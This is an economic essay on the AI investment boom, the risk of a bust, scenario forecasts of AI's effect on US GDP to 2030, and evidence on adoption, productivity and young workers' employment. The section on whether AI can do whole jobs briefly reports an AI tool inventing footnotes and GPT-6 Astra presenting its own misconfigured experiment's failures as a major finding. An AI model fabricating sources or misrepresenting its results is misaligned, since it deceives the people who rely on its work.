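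Perkins doubts that revenue can grow fourteenfold in four years. But that is slightly less than doubling every year, and *AI in 2030*, a report by the research group Epoch AI, found that the leading laboratories' revenue had been tripling annually. Epoch AI also argues that AI able to raise productivity significantly across the economy would be worth trillions of dollars, which would justify very large investments. Carpinelli and colleagues add that existing data centres are heavily used and that, at current prices, new ones could soon contribute as much to GDP through the services they sell as through their construction. GATE, a model of AI and growth, predicts far more investment than companies are making.

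The boom's weak point is the source of AI companies' revenue. According to Perkins, about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from 1 percent of their customers, mostly loss-making AI start-ups that depend on venture capital. If investors stopped funding these start-ups, some of that revenue would disappear. Households don't yet spend enough to replace it. Knightley cites bank data showing that only 2 to 3 percent of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. Recent revenue growth is good evidence that people want AI, but weaker evidence that established businesses will pay $2 trillion a year for it. Anthropic must now publish accounts as a listed company, which should make this easier to judge.

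### How a bust would run

A bust could start without a fall in investment. One company's capital spending is another's revenue, so if Amazon and Microsoft stopped increasing their orders, Nvidia's growth would stop, and its share price is based on continued growth.

Debt would spread the damage. Goldman Sachs estimates that companies issued $500 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 up to mid-November and will borrow another $420 billion in 2027 (Pringle, 2026, *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*). Some borrowing is hard to see in company accounts. Meta sold 80 percent of its $30 billion Hyperion data centre project in Louisiana to an investment firm, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion. Meta backs the debt by promising to rent the building for 20 years, but because the contract consists of five four-year leases, very little of it appears in Meta's accounts. Profits can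 also look healthier than they are during construction, because companies start depreciating a data centre only when it opens.

Disappointing revenue or higher interest rates might scare lenders. *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), an article on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, reports that the investor Ruchir Sharma thinks a rise in long-term rates is the most likely trigger. *华尔街集体预警* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that most economists expected the Federal Reserve to raise its own rate two or three times in the following four months. If lenders pulled back, smaller data-centre companies, some of which pay as much as 15 percent interest, would run out of money first. They would cancel orders, chipmakers' profits would fall, and share prices would drop across the industry. Richer households would then spend less, and builders would lay off workers.

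Perkins expects this to happen in early 2028. In his scenario American technology shares fall 40 percent, investors lose about $20 trillion, lenders lose $125 billion to $190 billion, and 800,000 jobs connected with building data centres disappear. US GDP falls by about 2 percent. He calls this a mild recession, because households and most firms have healthy finances and the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates.

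Neil Shearing of Capital Economics estimates that a retreat from AI investment would take only about 0.3 percentage points off US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Because the United States imports much of its AI equipment, cancelled orders would hurt Taiwan and Korea more. His colleague Stephen Brown says developers would probably finish projects already under way, as long as customers still wanted AI. Shearing's estimate and Perkins's larger one conflict less than they appear to. If American companies spend $1 trillion a year on AI and cut it by half, with three-quarters of the savings on imports, the direct loss to US output is about 0.4 percent. Most of Perkins's figure must therefore come from share prices and credit. At Knightley's rate of 1.5 cents of spending per dollar of wealth, a $20 trillion loss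 would cut consumption by about $300 billion, or 0.9 percent of GDP, if American households bore all of it.

Finance economists disagree about whether loans and investments from chipmakers to their own customers make this worse. Darrell Duffie of Stanford told the Chicago Booth panel that these deals make the industry more fragile. Jonathan Parker of MIT answered that they keep losses away from banks and pension funds. Campbell Harvey of Duke thought Nvidia's financing was small compared with its cash flow, unlike the loans telecoms equipment makers gave customers in 1999. But Torsten Slok counts about $700 billion of corporate commitments at Nvidia, nearly three years of profit at its latest rate. These commitments may not all be support for customers, but Harvey's reassurance looks too strong.

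The macroeconomists in the FT-Booth survey, whose results are dated 30 November, considered a collapse of AI spending the most likely cause of the next US recession. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that their most common answer for when the recession would start was 2029 or later. Their answer about the cause assumes that a recession happens, so it doesn't give the chance that AI spending will collapse. Menzie Chinn, who writes Econbrowser, points out that a collapse would be hard to separate from a stock market crash, since technology companies make up between a third and a half of the S&P 500's value. The big data-centre companies plan to raise their annual investment by $500 billion above its 2026 level, but Chinn doubts that lenders and investors will necessarily keep funding it.

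### What a bust would do to AGI dates

Epoch AI lists a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons AI development could slow before 2030. It found that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year. Continuing that growth to 2030 would require hardware costing hundreds of billions of dollars for the largest models, and few investors would pay for that just after a crash.

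The existing chips would still work, though, and would be cheaper to rent. When Epoch AI wrote, a leading training run used only about 2.5 percent of the world's installed capacity of advanced AI chips. A laboratory that used 10 percent could train a model with four times the computing power without any new chips. At the usual rate of growth, that increase takes nearly a year. If progress depended only on computing power, a two-year halt in chip purchases might therefore delay AGI by about one year. The delay would be longer if companies also stopped replacing old chips, and shorter if AI was already speeding up AI research.

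A crash in 2028 would come too late to affect the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027. It could easily push back Patel's date of 2030, but would have less effect on Erdil's date of 2040 because investment would have a decade to recover. It would also change who builds AGI. Perkins expects the technology giants to survive because of their strong finances while some independent AI developers default, so Google would be better placed to continue than a developer that still needs outside money.

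## How AI capability turns into economic output

AI companies can earn trillions of dollars a year only if their customers use AI to produce much more than they do now. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate how much more the United States might produce by the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September. The institute belongs to Anthropic, which sells AI, and two of the paper's inputs come from Anthropic's data on the use of its Claude models. Each forecast in the paper depends on certain assumptions about AI coming true, and Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the forecasts.

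In their task-based model, people or machines carry out the many tasks that together make up the economy's output. AI directly affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of American workers.

### Why scarce tasks hold back output

A task in the model is a type of work, such as reviewing contracts, and an instance is a single performance of it, such as one review. The distinction matters because a law firm may use AI for some contracts and not for others. A "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) function combines all the instances into total output *Y*:

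*Y* = ( Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) × yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

Here yᵢ is the output of instance *i*, and ωᵢ is its share of spending before AI. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and colleagues set it to 0.5, which simplifies the formula to

*Y* = 1 / Σ (ωᵢ² / yᵢ).

Suppose an economy consists only of drafting contracts and approving them, with half of all spending on each. If AI doubles the number of drafts while approvals stay the same, output rises by a third. Even unlimited drafts would at most double output, because somebody still has to approve them. In the full model, some drafters would move into approving, which loosens this limit. The example assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. That value is a judgement, since published estimates fall on both sides of one, and a higher value would make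 scarce tasks less of an obstacle.

### The inputs

The share of tasks AI can affect, *m*, weights each task by the wages paid for it before AI. Diffusion, *d*, is the share of instances of those tasks in which people use AI. The gain per use, *a*, is a logarithm, so *a* = 0.45 means an instance costs 36 percent less, equivalent to a 57 percent rise in productivity.

The automation share, ψ, is the fraction of AI use in which AI does the task itself rather than helping a worker do it faster. Automation can create new work for people, such as checking the AI's output, and ρ is the number of new tasks per automated task. The last input is how readily investors supply more capital, which here includes chips and data centres as well as ordinary machines and buildings.

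| Assumption for the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (*m*) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Diffusion (*d*) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gain per use (*a*) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share automated (ψ) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New tasks per automated task (ρ) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a website where readers can enter their own assumptions, compares its modest scenario to the arrival of the internet. Its extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. In that scenario, AI could do about 80 percent of cognitive work, which is close to AGI.

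### From the inputs to GDP

In the substantial scenario AI performs *m* × *d* = 12 percent of all instances, and each costs 0.45 less in logarithms. Wages make up 60 percent of the economy's costs, so the gain in total factor productivity is

Δ ln TFP ≈ 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a* = 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or about 3 percent. This step uses Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity in proportion to the spending on that part. Whether AI automates the work or helps a worker makes no difference here.

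It does make a difference to capital. When a machine takes over an instance, the money that used to pay a worker pays for capital instead. Demand for capital rises, so its rental cost *r* (the price of using it for a year) rises too, and investors supply more. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in *r*. Setting demand equal to supply gives

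Δ ln *r* ≈ [ *mda* + ((1 − ρ) − 0.5*a*) × ψ*md* / 0.4 ] / 3.83.

The term *mda* is the capital that a more productive economy needs anyway. The rest of the bracket is the capital that takes over people's work. It is smaller if automation creates new tasks for people. It is also smaller if automated work becomes very cheap, because total spending on that work then falls. The 0.4 is capital's share of income. The 3.83 is the supply response (3) plus the demand response (0.83), since firms use less capital when it costs more. In the substantial scenario, *r* rises by about 4.5 percent and the capital stock by about 14 percent, or 0.135 in logarithms.

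GDP then rises through both productivity and capital:

Δ ln GDP ≈ Δ ln TFP + 0.4 × Δ ln *K* = 0.032 + 0.4 × 0.135 = 0.086,

which is 9 percent. This is a rearrangement of the paper's own equation for output per worker. The same steps give the other two scenarios.

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Contribution of productivity (log) | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.144 |
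| Contribution of capital (log) | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.202 |
| GDP above the path without AI, by this formula | 1.7% | 9.0% | 41% |
| The same in the full model | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |
| GDP growth over the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The large gap in the extreme column comes from the labour market. The model's exact equations give about 43 percent if workers can change occupations freely. In the full model, workers have to search for new jobs, and 12 percent of the labour force is unemployed by 2030, so the economy produces less.

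In the model's extreme scenario, AI comes close to AGI, but GDP at the start of 2030 is only 40 percent higher than in mid-2026 because most of the growth comes at the end. An economy growing steadily at 15.4 percent a year would double in about four and a half years.

### How much capital the scenarios need

Capital contributes more than half of the GDP gain in every scenario, so the results depend heavily on the assumption about its supply. If the capital stock grew by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in its rental cost, GDP in the extreme scenario would end 21 percent higher instead of 32 percent. With unlimited capital at an unchanged price, GDP would end 43 percent higher.

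Without AI, the model's capital stock would be 3.5 times GDP, or roughly $117 trillion in 2030. The full model adds 14 percent (about $16 trillion) in the substantial scenario and 56 percent (about $66 trillion) in the extreme one. Chips wear out faster than buildings, so they have to earn back their cost sooner. If they lose a fifth of their value each year, a dollar of chips produces as much as about $2.30 of average capital, which reduces the investment needed to around $7 trillion and $29 trillion. Spread over three and a half years, that is $2 trillion and $8 trillion a year, not counting replacements for anything that wears out. The four largest technology companies plan to invest up to $740 billion worldwide in 2026.

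Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They argue this is reasonable because investors around the world finance computing power and companies can build it in a year or two. That makes the substantial scenario conceivable if the boom continues. But $8 trillion a year is about a quarter of US GDP, so the extreme scenario's 32 percent looks too high for 2030, even if AI becomes as capable as the scenario assumes.

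### Acemoglu's estimate of 2024

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used the same productivity formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and concluded that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He assumed that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks (*m* = 0.20), that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within a decade (*d* = 0.23), and that it would save 27 percent of the labour cost (*a* = 0.31).

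These inputs are almost exactly those of the modest scenario, in which TFP rises by 0.7 percent. The main difference is that Korinek and colleagues' scenario reaches this point by 2030. In the extreme scenario, each of the three inputs is about two and a half times Acemoglu's, and because the formula multiplies them, their product is more than sixteen times as large. Raising just one of Acemoglu's inputs by a factor of two and a half would still give a TFP gain below 2 percent.

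His numbers were reasonable at the time but are now old. The 27 percent came from experiments with early chatbots, and the 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, which is weak evidence about AI that writes software or reports.

### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is robots, so construction workers and care assistants gain nothing directly from AI in any scenario. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they doubt this would remain true much longer. They also leave out improvements to machines that were already doing work before 2024. AI speeds up research only slightly in the model, because the model leaves out important ways research and automation could accelerate each other. All of these omissions make the estimates too low.

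Other assumptions make the estimates too high. The model assumes that there are no recessions, financial crises or catastrophes, and that governments do not respond to events. It also assumes that workers who lose their jobs do not drag down the rest of the economy by spending less. The model leaves out the extra demand from building data centres, which was a large part of actual growth in 2026, and the value of AI to people at home, most of which GDP doesn't count.

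Anthropic reports that some economists who read a draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data. Some also doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of businesses that had recently used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, which also covers uses such as drafting emails, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows a rise on the newer question from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026.

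Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates that about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it by October, up from about 30 percent in February. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use in May at 40 percent in the information sector, 34 percent in finance and insurance, and 14 percent in retail.

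Other surveys find much higher rates of AI use. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The Census figure is lower partly because it counts a two-person shop as much as a national chain. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that weighting firms by their number of employees raises it from 18 to 32 percent.

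None of these figures measures *d*, because a firm that uses AI may use it for very little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues averaged 1.5 hours of use a week. Korinek and colleagues therefore set *d* at only 0.10 for mid-2026. That seems sensible, but nobody has measured *d* directly.

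Firms have become fairly good at predicting their own adoption of AI. In 2023 they expected the share using it to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to a government working paper reported by TechInformed. In late 2025 just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. Adoption also matched plans in the first half of 2025, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). Between December and May, 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI six months later. In October 24.6 percent were using it, slightly more than expected.

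The evidence on automation gives less support to the larger scenarios. In the Census data, 66 percent of firms that use AI use it only to help workers with their tasks. In Anthropic's records, by contrast, about half of conversations on the Claude website look like automation, as does about three quarters of use through other companies' software. But those records count uses rather than firms, so a few heavily automated firms can account for a large share of the total. If AI helped workers but never replaced them, the formula's GDP gain in the substantial scenario would fall from 9 percent to about 5 percent.

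### How much time AI saves

Korinek and colleagues base the gain per use on workplace trials and studies of leading firms, which suggest values of 0.30 to 0.45 today. Estimates from conversations with Claude are far higher, about 1.6, which would mean work gets done five times as fast. The trials are the better guide to output because they include the time people spend on all the work around the AI's answer.

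METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) suggests that the gain can grow quickly. METR randomly assigned people to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. That is a logarithmic gain of 0.59 between two models released less than a year apart, whereas *a* rises by only 0.10 a year even in the extreme scenario. But this was a pilot on a single programming task with an easily measured result, the kind of work at which AI is best. A claims manager or a teacher would probably gain much less from the same upgrade.

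Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, which is close to the modest scenario.

### Whether AI can do whole jobs

Standard tests of AI are a poor guide to *m* because they need tasks that are self-contained and easy to grade, and most work is neither. By early 2026, models had matched human experts on OpenAI's GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from many occupations, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that the effects on the economy were still small.

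The Remote Labor Index comes closer to actual work by measuring how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. At its launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects and earned $1,720. The data company Scale AI, which helped create the index, found that 46 percent of the failures were not of professional quality and 36 percent were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos or empty folders. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on about 21 percent. This rapid progress makes Acemoglu's inputs look low for work that a freelancer can do from a written brief.

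Epoch AI has been testing models on its own staff's work. In February the researcher Anson Ho tried to automate three of his tasks and could not automate any of them. One was to rebuild the website for the economic model GATE. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of the site's predictions were wrong. When Ho asked ChatGPT Atlas to publish an article, it made up the footnotes. He gave each task a 5 to 10 percent chance of being automated by the end of 2026.

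*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October the best models met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees. In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with the output limit set too low for the models under test, so 22 percent of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, but no model met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

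Hong and colleagues emphasise that a task scored at 65 percent is still a failure, because a person has to find and fix every mistake. Once a model's work is reliably good enough, people can hand the task over to it. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Scores can therefore climb for years with little effect on output, and then a small improvement can automate a task almost completely. If many tasks are close to that point, as Fable 5.2's results suggest, *m* and ψ could rise faster than the smooth curves in the model.

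### Why the paths look alike in 2026

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026: AI can affect 14 percent of tasks, and people use it for 10 percent of the instances. AI therefore performs 1.4 percent of the economy's work. From there *m* and *d* follow S-shaped curves, which rise slowly at first. The model's equations give these shares of all task instances:

| Start of | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
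|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| 2030 | 4.0% | 12% | 30% |

With AI performing 1.4 percent of the work at a gain of 0.35, total factor productivity is about 0.3 percent higher than it would otherwise be. Few executives would notice that in their own firm, and economists would have trouble finding it in national statistics. In the scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, GDP differs by no more than a few tenths of a percent up to mid-2026. For comparison, the latest revision to third-quarter growth alone changed the estimate of GDP by about 0.2 percent.

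AI's weak economic effects in 2026 are poor evidence for or against the extreme scenario, because at this stage it would look the same as one in which the effects stay small. In 2027 and 2028, GDP should begin to show which scenario is happening, but that will be too late to help anyone preparing for the superhuman AI researcher that the AI Futures Project forecasts for 2027.

Adoption gives an earlier signal. On an S-curve of this kind, the odds of use (the share using AI divided by the share not using it) grow at a constant rate. For *d*, the odds grow by 26 percent a year in the modest scenario, 67 percent in the substantial one and 110 percent in the extreme one. Among all US firms, the odds of using AI grew about 65 percent a year between November 2025 and October 2026, almost exactly the rate in the substantial scenario. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the odds roughly doubled,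 which is closer to the extreme scenario.

This comparison assumes that AI use spreads about as fast within firms as across them, but it could easily spread faster or slower within them. The comparison may also soon become harder to repeat, because some firms may answer a reworded survey question differently. Since 19 October, an executive order has required the Census Bureau to ask businesses about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, as Willison discovered.

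## Jobs, wages and unemployment before AGI

When AI takes over part of a job, the worker may spend more time on the rest, pick up new tasks, accept lower pay or find work elsewhere. Unemployment rises only if automation outpaces these adjustments. Korinek and colleagues calculate how this might affect workers in the United States by the start of 2030, using the same modest, substantial and extreme scenarios they use for GDP.

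### From automated tasks to unemployed workers

When an insurance company starts using AI to settle routine claims, its claims processors lose some work but gain new tasks, such as handling appeals against the AI's decisions. New tasks replace half of the automated ones in the modest scenario, a quarter in the substantial one and none in the extreme one. In the United States, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987 and then fell to about half the rate of automation, so the modest scenario continues the more recent pattern. Where AI only helps the processors work faster, each claim takes less time, but claims handling also becomes cheaper, so customers want more of it. In the model, this extra demand offsets half of the time saved.

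The model implies that by 2030, about 0.5 percent of all workers have to leave cognitive occupations in the modest scenario, 3 percent in the substantial one and 15 percent in the extreme one.

Insurers could keep all their staff if they cut pay far enough. But employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so Korinek and colleagues assume that wages close only half of the gap to that level each year. Until wages adjust, firms want fewer office workers than there are, and they begin by not replacing people who leave. About 0.6 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs each month, so a firm can shrink by about 7 percent a year without dismissing anyone. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9 percent in three and a half years. The claims processor would probably keep her job, but people looking for similar work would have a harder time finding it. In the extreme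 scenario, cognitive employment falls by 21.5 percent. Most of that fall comes towards the end, too fast for ordinary turnover to cover, so her employer lays her off.

In normal times, an unemployed office worker in the model has just over a 20 percent chance of finding a job each month, and about half find one within three months. But in the extreme scenario, other offices are cutting staff too. Care homes and building firms need people, but they prefer applicants with experience. A "search discount" of 0.17 means the claims processor's search for such a job is 17 percent as effective as that of someone who has already worked in those occupations. Korinek and colleagues base this figure on how often unemployed Americans moved between the two groups in the 2010s. They lower it to 0.08 in the substantial scenario and 0.04 in the extreme one, partly because managers and professionals move between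 the groups less often than sales and office staff, and partly because so many people would be searching at once.

The model's formula for matching people to jobs gives even an experienced applicant at most a 76 percent chance of being hired in a month, however many vacancies there are. A discount of 0.04 lowers that limit to about 3 percent for the claims processor when she looks for work outside an office. Unless another office hires her, she has about an even chance of still being unemployed almost two years later.

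The other occupations also need time to expand. Each month, they advertise only part of the extra jobs they want to fill.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search discount | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of extra jobs advertised each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Unemployment in 2030, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment in 2030, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
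| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Unemployment of 4.6 percent would be unremarkable, but 11.9 percent would exceed the peak after the 2008 financial crisis, when the annual rate reached just under 10 percent. In the extreme scenario, wages for non-office workers rise by a third because these workers have become scarce. The total income of all workers is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, and nearly all of the 32 percent gain in GDP goes to the owners of capital.

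The unemployment rate depends heavily on how quickly wages fall, so it could stay low despite a large loss of income. If office wages adjusted at once in the extreme scenario, they would end 42 percent below the path without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages closed a tenth of the gap each year, they would end 2.8 percent above that path, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

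The model understates how much people lose when they change occupation. It assumes that both groups earn the same wage before AI, so in the extreme scenario the claims processor would earn about 50 percent more as soon as a care home hired her. In practice, displaced workers who find new jobs typically take losses of 10 to 20 percent, mainly because some of them have to change occupation. The model also assumes that everyone who loses a job becomes unemployed, although in the past many such people have left the labour force.

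### Fewer jobs for young workers

In the substantial scenario, trouble would start with fewer vacancies rather than layoffs, and something like this seems to be happening to young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and compares employment across the groups.

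The first version of the study, in August 2025, became famous for finding a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, after controlling for shocks that affected whole firms. The August 2026 update uses a simpler measure. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at those ages fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

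Employment of young workers in exposed jobs has fallen mostly because firms are hiring fewer of them, even though the rate at which they leave these jobs has also fallen. The decline in employment is steepest in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks outright. Where they use it as an assistant, employment has held steady or grown, especially for workers over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, more easily than knowledge from experience.

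Wage data partly fit this explanation. *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Davis, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas) examines the tenth of American industries most exposed to AI. Employment there fell by 1 percent after late 2022, while employment nationally rose by 2.5 percent. Yet average wages in those industries rose by 8.5 percent, compared with 7.5 percent nationally. In computer systems design, employment fell by 5 percent and wages rose by 16.7 percent.

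Davis then separates occupations by their experience premium, the gap between the pay of experienced and entry-level workers. This premium is under 10 percent for fast-food cooks and over 100 percent for lawyers. A one-standard-deviation rise in AI exposure is associated with annual wage growth that is 0.28 percentage points lower in occupations with no experience premium and about 0.2 points higher in those with a very high one.

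Part of the rise in average wages may come from a change in who is employed. If a software firm stops hiring graduates, its average salary goes up even if nobody gets a raise. Among people who stayed with the same employer, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that basic pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations. Their data exclude bonuses and shares, which are an important part of pay in these jobs.

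### How much of the decline AI caused

Many employers in these occupations expanded rapidly during the pandemic and then faced sharply higher interest rates, so they might have hired fewer graduates even without AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026) favour this explanation. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, they found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

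Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that part of the decline is a return to normal. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones up to mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom. The remaining 17 came after late 2022 and continued after interest rates began to come down, which is hard to explain as a return to normal. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimate, though the sensitivity measure comes from data before 2020 and may not suit office work.

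Allowing for the share of college graduates in each occupation makes more difference. It halves the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues find between the most and least exposed occupations, from 18 to 9 percentage points. If graduates are struggling for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller number is the better estimate. But AI may be hurting graduates because it can do what they learned at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

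The strongest evidence against AI as the cause comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and office clerks. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared. They found no difference in earnings or hours by December 2024, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks. Some moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to affect the average.

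Young Danes also lost ground in exposed occupations. However, firms that encouraged chatbot use cut junior hiring no more than firms that didn't. If AI were replacing juniors in the firms that use it, those firms should have cut more. AI could still have reduced hiring everywhere, for instance if managers expected it to do junior work soon, or if staff used chatbots without encouragement, as about 40 percent did. The Danish results are therefore good evidence that chatbots weren't displacing workers by 2024, but little evidence about 2026, because the data end before AI agents could do much office work.

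The size of the American decline is uncertain as well. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed in ADP's payroll records, but by only 2 percent in the government's American Community Survey, a fall small enough to be due to chance. ADP's records contain few very small firms, so they would miss graduates who found work at start-ups. More recent evidence also suggests a decline. Dodini and Smith, also writing for the Dallas Fed, used millions of online job advertisements to show that openings in Texas fell in the occupations AI can automate. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, but the 19 percent estimate of its effect is likely too high.

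### Why unemployment has barely moved

In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, examined whether AI had affected unemployment. They measured exposure using only tasks for which people already use Claude at work, giving automated uses full weight and assistance half. They then compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent whose tasks hardly appear in Claude's usage records, such as cooks and lifeguards. The gap in unemployment between the groups has not changed significantly since ChatGPT's release. Their method would detect a change of about one percentage point, so it would pick up a white-collar recession that doubled the exposed group's rate from 3 to 6 percent.

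They also found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in exposed occupations has fallen by 14 percent since 2022, although this is only just statistically significant. People over 25 show no decline. The fall among young people is compatible with the lack of any rise in unemployment, because comparisons of unemployment by occupation leave out graduates who have never had a job. Those graduates may also go back to university or take a job in a shop.

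Young workers in exposed occupations are also a small part of the labour force. Atkinson, another Dallas Fed economist, calculates that even if every one of their lost jobs had created an unemployed person, national unemployment would be only 0.1 percentage points higher. Studies of the whole labour market can therefore find stability while graduates have real trouble. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab measured how quickly the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, they describe a broadly stable labour market. Their June 2026 update still found no link between AI use and employment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. In California, workers in exposed occupations had not filed unusually many unemployment claims by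 May, according to TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?*

The latest official figures are weaker but hard to interpret. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent, because 178,000 people left the labour force. Over the year, the labour force shrank by a million. Hourly wages rose by 3 percent while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so real pay fell.

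Output is growing quickly while employment is flat. AI replacing workers could explain this, but so could a shrinking supply of workers because of retirement or lower immigration. The economist Carl Weinberg favours the second explanation and calls the labour market "awesomely strong". That seems too optimistic, because employers competing for scarce workers would normally have to raise real wages. The job losses don't look like automation of office work either, since leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, while manufacturing and construction, helped by AI investment, gained 21,000.

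### Amodei's warning

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The earliest date in that range, May 2026, has passed without anything close to either, and the latest is May 2030.

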